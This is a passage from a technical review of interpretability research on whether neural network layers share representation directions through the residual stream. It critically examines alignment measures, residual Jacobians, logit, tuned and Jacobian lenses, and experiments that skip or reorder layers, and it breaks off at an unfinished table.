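The plain GELU network reached 94 per cent accuracy, more than the linear residual network, but its alignment was only 0.23. In a residual tanh network, Jeong and colleagues multiplied the input to the activation by 0.02. This network was slightly less accurate, at 93 per cent, but had an alignment of 0.95. The two networks differ in their activation as well as their connections, and the tanh result comes from a single run, but the comparison still shows that accuracy alone does not determine alignment.

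A convolutional network trained on the small colour images of CIFAR-10 shows a similar pattern. Training the ReLU version without residual connections lowered its accuracy from 0.88 to 0.75 and its alignment from 0.67 to 0.38. The simplest way to remove the confound would be to use a shallower plain network, which should train much better. Jeong and colleagues varied the depth and found an alignment of 0.82 with four layers, but they report this only for networks with residual connections.

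The alignment measure can also miss a shared frame completely, so a low score does not show that the layers lack one. With Adam set to make small updates, a residual ReLU network reached 97 per cent accuracy with an alignment of 0.05. Its layers still shared a frame because of the residual connections, but its weights had barely moved from their random starting values, which hid whatever the updates had in common.

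### Which side of a matrix aligns in a Transformer

The role of the residual stream can be tested within a single Transformer, without a second network for comparison. If the stream is what layers have in common, each matrix should align with its neighbours on the side that connects to the stream, which is the input side for matrices that read from it and the output side for matrices that write to it.

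Jeong and colleagues tested this on small Transformers with eight layers and about 34 million parameters, which they trained on Wikipedia text, and on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The gated MLPs in these models have two read matrices. The output of the gate matrix goes through the activation function, and the output of the up matrix does not. Chance alignment is about 0.05 in the small models and 0.01 in Llama.

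| Matrix | Side that touches the stream | Small Transformer | Small, no residual connections | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Input | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Key | Input | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Value | Input | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Gate | Input | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Up | Input | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Attention output | Output | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| MLP output | Output | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

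The model trained without residual connections had a perplexity of 1,700, against 42 for the normal one. It had learned very little about language, so its numbers are not a fair test. Its failure also doesn't prove that Transformers need residual connections, since Jeong and colleagues tried only one training recipe. Li and Papyan's experiments, discussed below, used image classifiers, not Transformers. Settling the question would require measuring cosines and CKA from layer to layer in a Transformer that trains well without residual connections. High CKA with low cosines in that model would be much clearer evidence of separate codes than any result from a failed model.

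The contrast between the two sides of a matrix is better evidence, because both sides went through the same training. In ViT-Base/16, a vision Transformer, the query matrices and the attention output matrices both had an alignment of 0.59 on the side of the residual stream and 0.03 on the other side. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a language model in which the keys and values of all heads pass through one compressed vector, shows the same contrast. The matrix that computes this vector from the stream aligned at 25 times the chance level, while the matrices that take the vector as input were at chance.

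The MLPs of ViT-Base/16 are an exception. Their first matrix had an alignment of 0.87 on the stream side, but also 0.86 on the hidden-layer side. We would not expect hidden layers to align, since each can order its neurons in any way. But if most entries of the leading direction have the same sign in both layers, the cosine is high in any order. It is about 0.64 for two random vectors with only positive entries. We should probably give less weight to the alignment on the stream side too, because a leading direction may reflect an offset that all vectors share instead of a feature that distinguishes them.

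Value matrices hardly align even though they read from the stream. Jeong and colleagues point out that no nonlinear function acts directly on the values. When they added one to the small Transformer, alignment rose from 0.20 to 0.33 on the stream side and from 0.04 to 0.47 on the value-space side, with nearly the same perplexity. No residual connection links the value spaces of different layers, so the larger increase there is another sign that the measure detects more than shared codes.

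The free choice of coordinates in the value spaces suggests a related explanation. Suppose a value matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), so it amplifies (1, 0) most. If we divide the first value coordinate by 4 and multiply the matching column of the output matrix by 4, the head computes the same function. But the value matrix now has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), so it amplifies (0, 1) most. The leading direction of a value matrix is therefore partly arbitrary. The product of the output and value matrices avoids this ambiguity because rescaling doesn't change it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the product's output-side alignment is 0.80.

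Four of the five other language models that Jeong and colleagues examined show this pattern, but in Gemma-3-12B the write matrices have little in common from layer to layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the query and key matrices align at only 0.20 and 0.14. Both models have residual connections, so these connections make alignment possible but do not guarantee it.

### Do different blocks respond to the same directions?

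In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2023) computed the residual Jacobian of each block. This matrix shows how much each coordinate of the block's write, excluding the identity path, changes when we slightly change each coordinate of its input. If the block is linear, the Jacobian is its weight matrix, but for a nonlinear block it depends on the input.

They took the leading input and output directions of one block's Jacobian and expressed another block's Jacobian in terms of them. If the two blocks pair up the same directions, the resulting matrix has large entries only on its diagonal. In a residual image classifier trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, nearly every pair of blocks with the same width produced a visible diagonal among the 30 leading directions. The input and output directions also matched each other. A small change to a block's input along one of these directions therefore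 changes what the block adds to its input along the same direction, and other blocks respond in the same way.

Li and Papyan trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with and without residual connections. Without these connections, the diagonals disappeared except in comparisons of a block with itself. The researchers used eight blocks because a 16-block network without residual connections did not converge.

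This comes closer to shared directions than the alignment of a single singular vector does, but it covers only a few directions. In networks trained on 4, 6, 8, 10 and 100 classes, the number of aligned directions grew with the number of classes. The blocks apparently agree on the directions that separate the classes, but the experiment doesn't show whether they agree on features that play no part in separating them.

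Li and Papyan also prove, for a simplified model with two classes, that one of the best solutions has all Jacobians aligned. This results from combining residual connections with weight decay. Suppose two blocks have to make the vector (1, 0) four times as long, and the penalty is the sum of their squared weights.

| Network | What the two blocks do | Final length | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | Each doubles the vector along its own direction | 4 | 2 |
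| Residual | The first writes (0, 1), the second doubles the result | 2.83 | 2 |
| Plain | Each doubles the vector along its own direction | 4 | 8 |
| Plain | The first doubles it and turns it, the second doubles the result | 4 | 8 |

For the same weight decay penalty, a block in the residual network lengthens the vector more by writing along its existing direction than by writing perpendicular to it. In the plain network, the choice of intermediate direction makes no difference. Weight decay alone does not align separate spaces, but with residual connections it favors blocks that build on a direction already in use. This incentive is more specific than the one MadHatter suggested, though it applies only to features that the network needs to amplify.

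In *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) examined 38 language models and found the same alignment of Jacobians after training but not at initialisation. The untrained models have the same residual connections, so the connections alone do not align the Jacobians. The study did not include Transformers without residual connections.

Aubry and colleagues also report that better-aligned models tend to have higher benchmark scores. But their measure of misalignment sums the off-diagonal entries without dividing by the size of the Jacobian, so a model whose blocks react less strongly would seem better aligned. This could explain part of the correlation.

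### Subtracting the stream after training

*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) reports that a linear map predicts each layer's vectors almost perfectly from the previous layer's. In the language models tested, the linearity score was close to 1 for nearly all layers, where 1 means the best linear map makes no error and 0 means it explains none of the variation.

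Subtracting the previous layer's state from each state, which leaves only what the layer wrote, lowered the score considerably. The models had been trained with the residual connection in place, although some later papers describe the subtraction as removing it. The result therefore concerns what the connection contributes to the score, not what a network would learn without it.

That contribution is large because the layers' writes are short compared with the stream, as Razzhigaev and colleagues also observe. Suppose a layer writes a vector one tenth as long as the state it receives, and no linear map can predict anything about this write. Guessing that the state stays the same leaves an error of about 0.1² = 0.01, so the score is still 0.99. A near-perfect score is therefore compatible with entirely nonlinear writes, and with any rotation between layers, since a rotation is linear. The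 high cosine similarity between adjacent states is stronger evidence for shared directions, and it also follows from the short writes. But it is weak evidence about layers that are far apart, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

### Deleting a layer from plain and residual networks

We can also test whether a later layer can still use an earlier state by deleting a layer between them. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted layers from trained image classifiers without retraining them. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer network without residual connections reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, grouped into 54 blocks, removing one block usually made no noticeable difference.

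The formulas for two blocks show what changes. The residual network computes

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

Deleting the first block of a residual network changes the input of f₂ from y₀ + f₁(y₀) to y₀. The input loses one term, but the y₀ term is unchanged. In a plain network, the same deletion changes the input from f₁(y₀) to y₀, so f₂ receives a vector from a different space, with an encoding it was not trained on.

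The two networks differ in depth as well as in their codes. The plain network has only 15 layers, so each one does a larger share of the computation. That can't fully explain why deleting a single layer harms it more, because the residual network's error was only about 0.2 after it lost 10 of its 54 blocks, compared with 0.9 for guessing. But a plain layer both changes the code and computes new features, and deleting it removes both. To separate the two effects, we could replace the deleted layer with the best linear map, which would translate the code without doing the nonlinear computation. Veit and colleagues did not try this.

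"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" explains the result by the number of paths through the network. An input can pass through each block or around it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. This count does not explain why the remaining paths still work. They work only if f₂ can extract something useful from y₀ alone, which requires the relevant features to lie in directions that f₂ already reads.

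The blocks that reduce the image's resolution mattered most. Their skip connections project the state instead of passing it on unchanged, so the frame may change. But these blocks also do an unusual job, which alone might explain the larger drop.

Veit and colleagues also swapped pairs of blocks with matching sizes. The error rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled, and a few swaps raised it only modestly. A block can therefore make some use of states from other depths, though it works best at its original depth.

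Their gradient measurements suggest how the blocks become so tolerant. A path's gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. Most of the gradient that reached the start of the network came along paths of 10 to 34 layers, which pass through about 5 to 17 of the 54 blocks and skip the rest on the identity path. The early layers therefore learned mainly from gradients that skipped most of the later blocks, which favours writing features in a form that distant blocks can use directly.

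## Can one decoder read every layer?

The last matrix that reads from the residual stream is the output matrix, which turns the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If all the residual-width spaces shared directions, this matrix should also give sensible scores for earlier states. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens, because a score before the softmax is usually called a logit.

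### The logit lens on one prompt

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, a hidden size of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the model has to continue "We train GPT-3, an aut", from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. To read the state at "aut" after layer 20, for instance, we would take these steps:

1. Run the model on the text and save the vector that leaves layer 20 at this position.
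2. Normalise the vector in the same way as the model normalises its last state.
3. Multiply it by the output matrix, which gives 50,257 scores.
4. Apply the softmax and look at the tokens with the highest probabilities.

Applying the final decoder to the output of layer 20 amounts to deleting layers 21 to 48. After "GPT-3, an", the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the top token at some intermediate layers was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and at later layers it became the correct "oregressive".

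To illustrate what the test assumes, suppose the only tokens are "oreceptor" and "oregressive", with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and there is no normalisation.

| State | Vector | Scores | Probability of "oregressive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 0.27 |
| Last layer | (1, 4) | 1 and 4 | 0.95 |
| Early layer, code rotated by a quarter turn | (−1, 2) | −1 and 2 | 0.95 |

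The last row contains the same guess as the first, but the lens gives the opposite answer because it decodes every layer with the final layer's directions. With a real vocabulary, a layer that used unrelated directions would decode to arbitrary words. Sensible guesses at intermediate layers are therefore evidence that those layers share directions with the final layer, at least for the features that determine the next token.

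nostalgebraist made the same point, noting that each layer could rotate the stream without losing any information and that the lens would then fail. The proposed explanation was that residual connections make it easy to leave a vector as it is, while weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones. This was the year before MadHatter made a similar suggestion.

After the first layer, the readings were already closer to the final prediction than to the input token. nostalgebraist had expected them to change gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, so a strong trace of the input token in the residual stream would predict that token again. This may explain why the early layers remove or outweigh it. They do not always erase it, since in many cases the input token still ranked in the hundreds or thousands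 among the 50,257 tokens.

### Failures that do not require a change of direction

The lens works much worse on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even with a variant that keeps the model's last layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token.

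The decoder can rank the input token first even when the layers use the same directions, so different directions may not explain all of these results. In a model that uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, this would happen if the early blocks left the token's vector in place and wrote their predictions more weakly than that vector.

A constant offset can also make the lens wrong. Suppose the later blocks in the toy example write (0, 3) for every input. The early state (2, 1) then becomes (2, 4), so the model's final prediction is "oregressive", but the lens gives "oreceptor". Every direction still has the same meaning. The error arises because the lens treats the later writes as zero, when their average is (0, 3).

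Belrose and colleagues measured how strongly the lens favours some tokens over others by comparing its average prediction over a large body of text with the model's average final prediction. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The average final predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

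Belrose and colleagues also compared the covariance matrices of the states, which describe how much the states vary along each direction. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two coordinates that vary so much that they dominate the comparison. Without these two, similarity falls smoothly as the distance between layers grows, which they call representational drift. However, like the principal components in SliceGPT, the covariance can change even if every feature keeps its direction.

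### Training a map for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for both an offset and a change of directions. Before applying the logit lens to a state h from layer ℓ, it multiplies the state by a matrix A and adds a vector b:

TunedLens₍ₗ₎(h) = LogitLens(A₍ₗ₎h + b₍ₗ₎).

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and then adds an offset. In the toy example, the matrix A could undo the quarter turn and the offset b could add the missing (0, 3).

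Belrose and colleagues freeze the language model and train each map to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction, averaged over positions in a text. A starts as the identity matrix, so the map changes the stream only where doing so improves the match. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens.

The maps are fairly small because every layer still uses the model's own output matrix. For the GPT-2 model above, A would have 2.56 million entries, while a new output matrix for each layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues also tried training new output matrices, but this took longer and often gave worse perplexity.

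In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. It also had much less bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Questions that a model learns late in training should also need more layers before the lens's top answer stops changing. In a test on Pythia 12B, this correlation was stronger for the tuned lens than for the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.585 for the tuned lens and −0.340 for the logit lens. On the inference task MNLI, the logit lens had a slightly higher correlation, 0.435 against 0.395.

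The most direct test of whether one decoder can serve several layers is to use a map on a layer it was not trained for. Belrose and colleagues did this for every pair of layers in Pythia 12B and measured how much the prediction loss rose. The increase was small for nearby layers and larger for layers whose covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). Maps trained on layers with the two outlier coordinates also did worse on layers without them than maps transferred in the opposite direction.

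Transfer between layers is better evidence for shared directions than each map's success on its own layer, because a map that works for two layers must read the prediction from similar directions in both. Such transfer is expected between adjacent layers, since each layer usually changes the residual stream only a little. Loss rises as the layers get farther apart, so one fixed map does not fit the whole stack equally well, although differences in offset or scale could account for part of the rise.

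The maps also carry over to fine-tuned models. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. The transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse on web text and not significantly different on conversations. This agrees with Sweeney's finding that fine-tuning leaves nearly all of a model's coordinates in place.

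### Does the map do some of the model's work?

A successful affine map shows only that two spaces share information, because the map can undo a rotation between them. Belrose and colleagues point out that earlier researchers used affine maps to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of a separately trained network, with little loss of performance. Two spaces can therefore pass this test even if their coordinate systems are unrelated.

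The map might also add information of its own. Belrose and colleagues argue that their training objective prevents this, since the lens is trained to match the model's predictions and information the model lacks would not improve the match. But the lens could still add information that the model computes only in later layers. Suppose an early state encodes only that the current word is "Barack". A matrix can learn to map the vector for "Barack" to the output vector for "Obama". The lens would then predict "Obama" at a layer where the model has not yet computed it, and this would lower the training loss because the model's final prediction is also "Obama".

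Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the directions in the stream that most affect the lens's prediction, then replaced the component along each direction with its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the ten most influential dimensions with values from another text. The lens's and the model's predictions tended to shift in similar ways, more so at later layers.

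These tests make it unlikely that the lens depends on features the model doesn't use. But they would not detect the shortcut in the "Barack" example, because removing "Barack" from the early state lowers the probability of "Obama" whether the lens or a later layer connects the two names.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found signs of such shortcuts. They chose prompts that require a known intermediate step and checked which lens revealed it. For a question that leads through "Mars" to the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" as its top token from about 38 per cent of the way through the network, with "Mars" only further down its list. Across six sets of prompts, the tuned lens recovered fewer intermediate steps than the logit lens, although it predicted the final output better at every depth.

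They also compared the two parts of the tuned lens, the matrix A and the vector b. In roughly the first third of the layers, A was practically the identity, and removing b made the readings nearly the same as those of the logit lens. The improvement in these layers came from adding b, the same vector, to every state, so it is not evidence that the states' directions differ from the final ones. To use a tuned lens as evidence of drift, we need to know how far A departs from the identity, not just how much the predictions improve.

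In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) report a different result from affine lenses they trained on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two largest models, the affine lens predicted the model's final top token at about 20 per cent of positions after the first layer, while the logit lens almost never did so until the last part of the network. They conclude that the prediction is present from the start but poorly aligned with the output matrix.

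A constant vector favours the same tokens everywhere, so it is unlikely to produce a rate of 20 per cent. The matrix probably contributes, but it could do so by learning which word usually follows which. Training a lens on the token table's vectors, before any layer has run, would show how much of the 20 per cent can be obtained from the current token alone.

Lombardo and colleagues also examined how the correction changes with depth. They wrote the lens matrix as I + D, where D is the departure from the identity, and found the directions in the residual stream to which D responds most strongly. The overlap between the directions of adjacent layers rises over about the first 20 per cent of the network, stays fairly steady for the next 59 per cent and falls over the last 21 per cent.

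This could mean that the way the model encodes the prediction changes fastest at the two ends of the network. But the measure ignores the size of D, and when D is close to zero, D's strongest directions are mostly noise. D should shrink towards the end of the network, because the last state needs no translation, so part of the final drop may come from noise rather than a change in the encoding.

LoRA-Lens, an earlier method that Lombardo and colleagues cite, matches the full lens with a D whose rank is only about 3 to 10 per cent of the hidden size. With a rank of 5 per cent, the map leaves every vector in the other 95 per cent of the input dimensions unchanged. This is consistent with a stream that mostly keeps its directions and needs correction in only a few. But training does not push the lens to correct directions that don't affect the prediction, so the remaining 95 per cent may include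 features whose directions change between layers.

### Using the later layers as the translator

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, replace the trained map with one they calculate from the model's own later layers. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose we change a state from (1, 0) to (1.01, 0), and the final state changes from (3, 5) to (3, 5.01). An increase of 0.01 along the first axis has become an increase of 0.01 along the second. A table of such responses for every input and output coordinate is a Jacobian matrix. For layer ℓ, the J-lens averages these matrices:

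J₍ₗ₎ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h₍ₗ₎,t,

where t is the position of the change and t′ is the same or a later position. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read a state, the method multiplies it by J₍ₗ₎ and then applies the final normalisation and output matrix as usual.

This lets the J-lens follow a feature that changes direction. The block that moved "plural" from the first axis to the second turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₁ + x₂), so its Jacobian has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) and maps (1, 0) to (0, 1). The logit lens reads "plural" from the second axis of the early state and gets 0, while the J-lens gets 1. If what the later blocks add does not depend on the state, the Jacobian is the identity and the two lenses agree.

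Averaging leaves only the effects that are reasonably consistent across texts. If a feature raises a word's score in half the texts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the effects average to zero and the J-lens misses them. With as few as ten texts, the J-lens recovered intermediate steps better than both other lenses.

Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered its layers on a scale from 0 to 100, regardless of how many it has. The lenses gave useful readings at the following depths.

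| Depth | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | Mostly noise | Mostly noise |
| 38 to 58 | Intermediate concepts | Few useful readings |
| 62 to 92 | Intermediate concepts | More and more of the same concepts |
| After 92 | The next token | The next token |

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the state's components along the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

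Several later computations can also use the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in prompts that asked for a country's capital, language or continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

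The J-lens also gives a rough measure of how far token directions shift between a given layer and the output. For each token, we can compare the J-lens direction at that layer with the token's direction in the output matrix. The average cosine similarity between them rises from near zero to about 0.7 between depths 38 and 58 and approaches 1 in the last few layers.

But a cosine of 0.7 can occur without features moving, since blocks may have added to them without removing anything. For example, if a later block adds the first coordinate to the second, a token with output vector (0, 1) has the J-lens direction (1, 1), because increasing either coordinate of the earlier state raises the token's score, and the cosine between these two vectors is 0.71.

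The near-zero cosines in the first third of the layers are even harder to interpret. At these depths, the J-lens directions for all tokens lie in a small part of the stream, so they cannot match output vectors that span nearly all of it. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers contain few concepts the model could express in words or whether the lens fails to find them.

The lens also covers only a small part of each state. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the states from a few J-lens directions at a time, those directions never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions did. Each direction represents a single token, so concepts without a one-token name may be missing. The exchanges show that the part the lens covers has a large effect on some answers, but not whether the rest of the stream, including much of its grammatical information,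 keeps the same directions across layers.

### Reading the weights without running the model

We can also apply the output matrix to the model's weights. An MLP neuron's write vector has the same number of dimensions as a state, so its dot product with each token's vector in the output matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes. Geva and colleagues used this method in 2022 to interpret write vectors. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended it to read vectors and attention heads.

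For a neuron, this produces one list of tokens for its input weights and another for its output weights. For an attention head, Dar and colleagues multiply pairs of its matrices, such as the value and output matrices. Multiplying the result by token vectors on both sides gives a table of scores for token pairs. In GPT-2 medium, one head's strongest pairs matched "Anne" and "Marie" with "woman" and "women", and another's included "East" with "Middle". The top tokens for one MLP vector were almost all names of months.

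This lets us name parts of the inner spaces even if those spaces don't share a frame with the residual stream. The names should be most reliable for MLP neurons and for the matrix products in an attention head, because neither depends on an arbitrary choice of frame. Dar and colleagues also project single columns of the query, key and value matrices. In GPT-2, these columns do depend on such a choice, so their names are partly arbitrary.

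A neuron's two lists often differ. Only about 5 per cent of GPT-2 medium's neurons have at least 15 tokens in common between their top 100 for reading and their top 100 for writing. Even so, an overlap of 15 is far above the average of about 0.2 expected by chance. Lists of top tokens also omit what a neuron suppresses. In the fruit example, the neuron for "apple and banana together" suppresses "yum", so "yum" would be at the bottom of its write list.

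Dar and colleagues chose their example heads by hand and left out normalisation and biases. Their derivation requires an inverse of the token table, but the standard inverse gave poor token lists, so they used the transpose. The examples show that many weights at different depths align with the token vectors, but they don't show what share of all weights do.

They also compared two copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, trained from different random starts. After they projected the weights onto the shared vocabulary, each layer of one copy matched the corresponding layer of the other well. They did not need to fit a rotation between the copies, because each network's token vectors use the same coordinate system as its weights. The vocabulary can therefore be used to compare networks whose coordinate systems are unrelated.

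They used the same link to transfer a trained film-review classifier into another network. Without further training, it reached 70 per cent accuracy in 30 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. This translation is much less reliable than a fitted map, but it uses only the two token tables.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether later weights act more strongly on the directions their lens finds than on other directions. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the next MLP amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. They also identified attention heads that copy J-lens directions between positions with little distortion. When they applied one random rotation to the whole set of directions, preserving the angles between them, they found no heads that copied the rotated set nearly as well. The heads are therefore adapted to these particular directions.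 Some match between the directions and the later weights is expected, though, because the J-lens calculates its directions from the effects of these same later layers.

### Putting a state into another layer

All these methods express a state in tokens. A test that needs no vocabulary copies the state from one layer into another and lets the remaining layers process it. If the features lie along the directions that the receiving layers use, the output should reflect the original content.

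Patchscopes, the best-known framework for this, can copy the state into a different text that prompts the model to put the state's content into words. For example, we could save the state for "spider" from a middle layer and insert it into an earlier layer at the last word of "cat cat, tree tree, x". The model should then continue with "spider". Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can express ideas that take several words, but they take more compute and the model may produce a description that the state does not support. Lombardo and colleagues group Patchscopes with the tuned lens because Patchscopes can apply an affine map to the state before inserting it. Success without such a map is evidence of shared directions, whereas success with one again shows only shared information.

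The residual stream's norm grows with depth, which complicates the result. A late state usually has a larger norm than the one it replaces, so the receiving layers change its direction less. If it reaches the output almost unchanged, the test is close to the logit lens, and we learn little about the layers in between. We could rescale the state to the receiving layer's usual norm, but if the model still fails, the reason might be that the layer normally receives different features at that depth, rather than that it represents features differently.

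A transfer in the other direction, from an earlier layer to a later one in the same text, is equivalent to skipping the layers in between at that position. Skipping all the remaining layers gives the logit lens, while skipping just one layer at every position gives the deletion that Veit and colleagues tried on image classifiers.

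## Do trained layers still work when skipped, swapped or repeated?

The deletion test that Veit and colleagues used on image classifiers also works for language models. In Llama-2-7B, layer 6 normally receives the output of layer 5. If we skip layer 5, layer 6 receives the output of layer 4 instead. We can also swap layers 5 and 6, so that layer 4's output goes to layer 6, then to layer 5, then to layer 7. The weights stay frozen, so no layer can adapt to its new input. If every layer represented information in its own way, we would expect the model to fail.

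Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran many such tests in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, who can add to a canvas in almost any order as long as they all understand paintings in the same way. They initially hypothesized that residual connections during training lead these layers to share a representation space.

### Rearranging the layers of Llama-2 and BERT

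The main tests used Llama-2-7B and BERT-Large, which has 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Sun and colleagues changed a block of middle layers, gradually widening it, and left the layers at both ends as they were. They tried six changes, listed here from least to most harmful.

| Change | What the middle layers do |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All process the same state, and their average output goes through them again, for three rounds |
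| Random order | Run one after another in a random order (average of ten orders) |
| Reversed order | Run from last to first |
| Parallel | All process the same state once, and the next layer receives their average output |
| Skip | Do not run |
| Middle repeat | Copies of the centre layer run in their place |

For Llama-2-7B, the ranking uses the median score on five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the unchanged model. Most changes lowered performance gradually, but middle repeat quickly lowered it to the level of guessing.

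Scores fell most steeply on GSM8K (maths word problems) and ARC (science exam questions), and less steeply on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. When the layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. In a GSM8K problem about the total cost of three sets of clothes, the parallel model set up the right multiplications but calculated 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 and 3 × 42 as 142.

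Sun and colleagues also skipped single layers and switched neighbouring ones on LAMBADA, a word prediction task. The model tolerated these changes in its middle layers but not in the first and last few. BERT showed similar trends on a set of language tasks, but the standard procedure for these tasks includes fine-tuning, which could have helped it adapt to the changes.

### When the order of two layers matters

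A toy example shows why some tasks might depend more on layer order. Suppose there is no normalisation and the stream starts at (1, 0, 0). Layer A reads the first axis and adds that value to the second. Layer B adds to the third axis, and it reads either the first axis or the second, where A writes.

| How the layers run | B reads the first axis | B reads what A wrote |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
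| B, then A | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Neither | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A twice | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Parallel, one round | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| Parallel, two rounds | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0.25) |

The order matters only if B depends on A's result. Arithmetic presumably involves more of these dependent steps than common-sense questions do, which would explain why performance drops most on GSM8K. Even then, B fails because it runs before A's result is available, not because the two layers represent information differently.

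The example also suggests why several parallel rounds work better than one. If M layers receive the same state x and write f₁(x) to f_M(x), their average output is

x + (f₁(x) + … + f_M(x)) / M.

Each layer therefore contributes only 1/M of its usual write per round, so restoring the full amount takes about M rounds. This fits the finding that the best number of rounds was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that more rounds also help because some layers contribute only after others have supplied the right input. In the toy example, B can use A's result only from the second round onwards.

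### Could small writes explain the results?

Skipping a layer is a weak test of shared semantics, because most layers change the residual stream only a little. The next layer still receives almost its usual input, so it should work almost as usual however the skipped layer encoded its output.

The random order is harder to explain in this way, because it did better than skipping. Suppose a layer normally writes a vector w of length 1. Skipping it leaves an error of length 1 in the stream. If the layer instead runs out of order and writes w′, also of length 1, the error is

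‖w′ − w‖ = √(2 − 2c),

where c is the cosine between w′ and w. This is less than 1 only if c is above 0.5. A displaced layer that wrote in a random direction would leave an error of about 1.41, which is worse than not running at all.

Benchmark scores do not measure the length of this error, so 0.5 is only a rough guide. But displaced layers probably still write much of what they normally write, which means they can read states from other depths. This is much better evidence for shared directions than the skipping result.

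This evidence mainly concerns features already in the residual stream before the middle block. In the parallel test, every middle layer receives the early layers' output, and none receives another middle layer's output until the next round. The benchmark scores therefore don't show whether features that the middle layers create also keep their directions.

### Are there three separate spaces?

Sun and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between the states after different layers. The middle states were similar to each other and less similar to those at the ends. The layers outside this middle group were the first two and last two in Llama-2-7B, and about the first three and the last one or two in Llama-2-13B.

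From this they infer that the model may have separate spaces for its beginning, middle and end layers. They think the inference is stronger because the layers that stand out in the cosines are also the ones the model needs in order to work.

However, large writes could produce both results without changing how the stream encodes features. A long write perpendicular to the stream lowers the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output even if every existing feature keeps its direction, and skipping that layer removes most of what the next layer normally receives.

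Since all the layers share one frame, the beginning, middle and end of the network can differ only in which features they contain or in the directions that represent those features. The experiments do not distinguish between the two.

### Why copies of one layer do more harm than no layer

Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer (Middle repeat) does substantial damage, which suggests that the middle layers do different jobs even if they share a representation space.

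A layer with the wrong function does more harm than a missing one. A likely reason is that copies of a layer tend to write similar vectors, which add up along one direction. Suppose M layers normally write perpendicular vectors, each one tenth as long as the stream, and each copy writes exactly what the centre layer writes.

| Layers affected | Error after skipping them | Error after replacing them with copies |
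|---|---|---|
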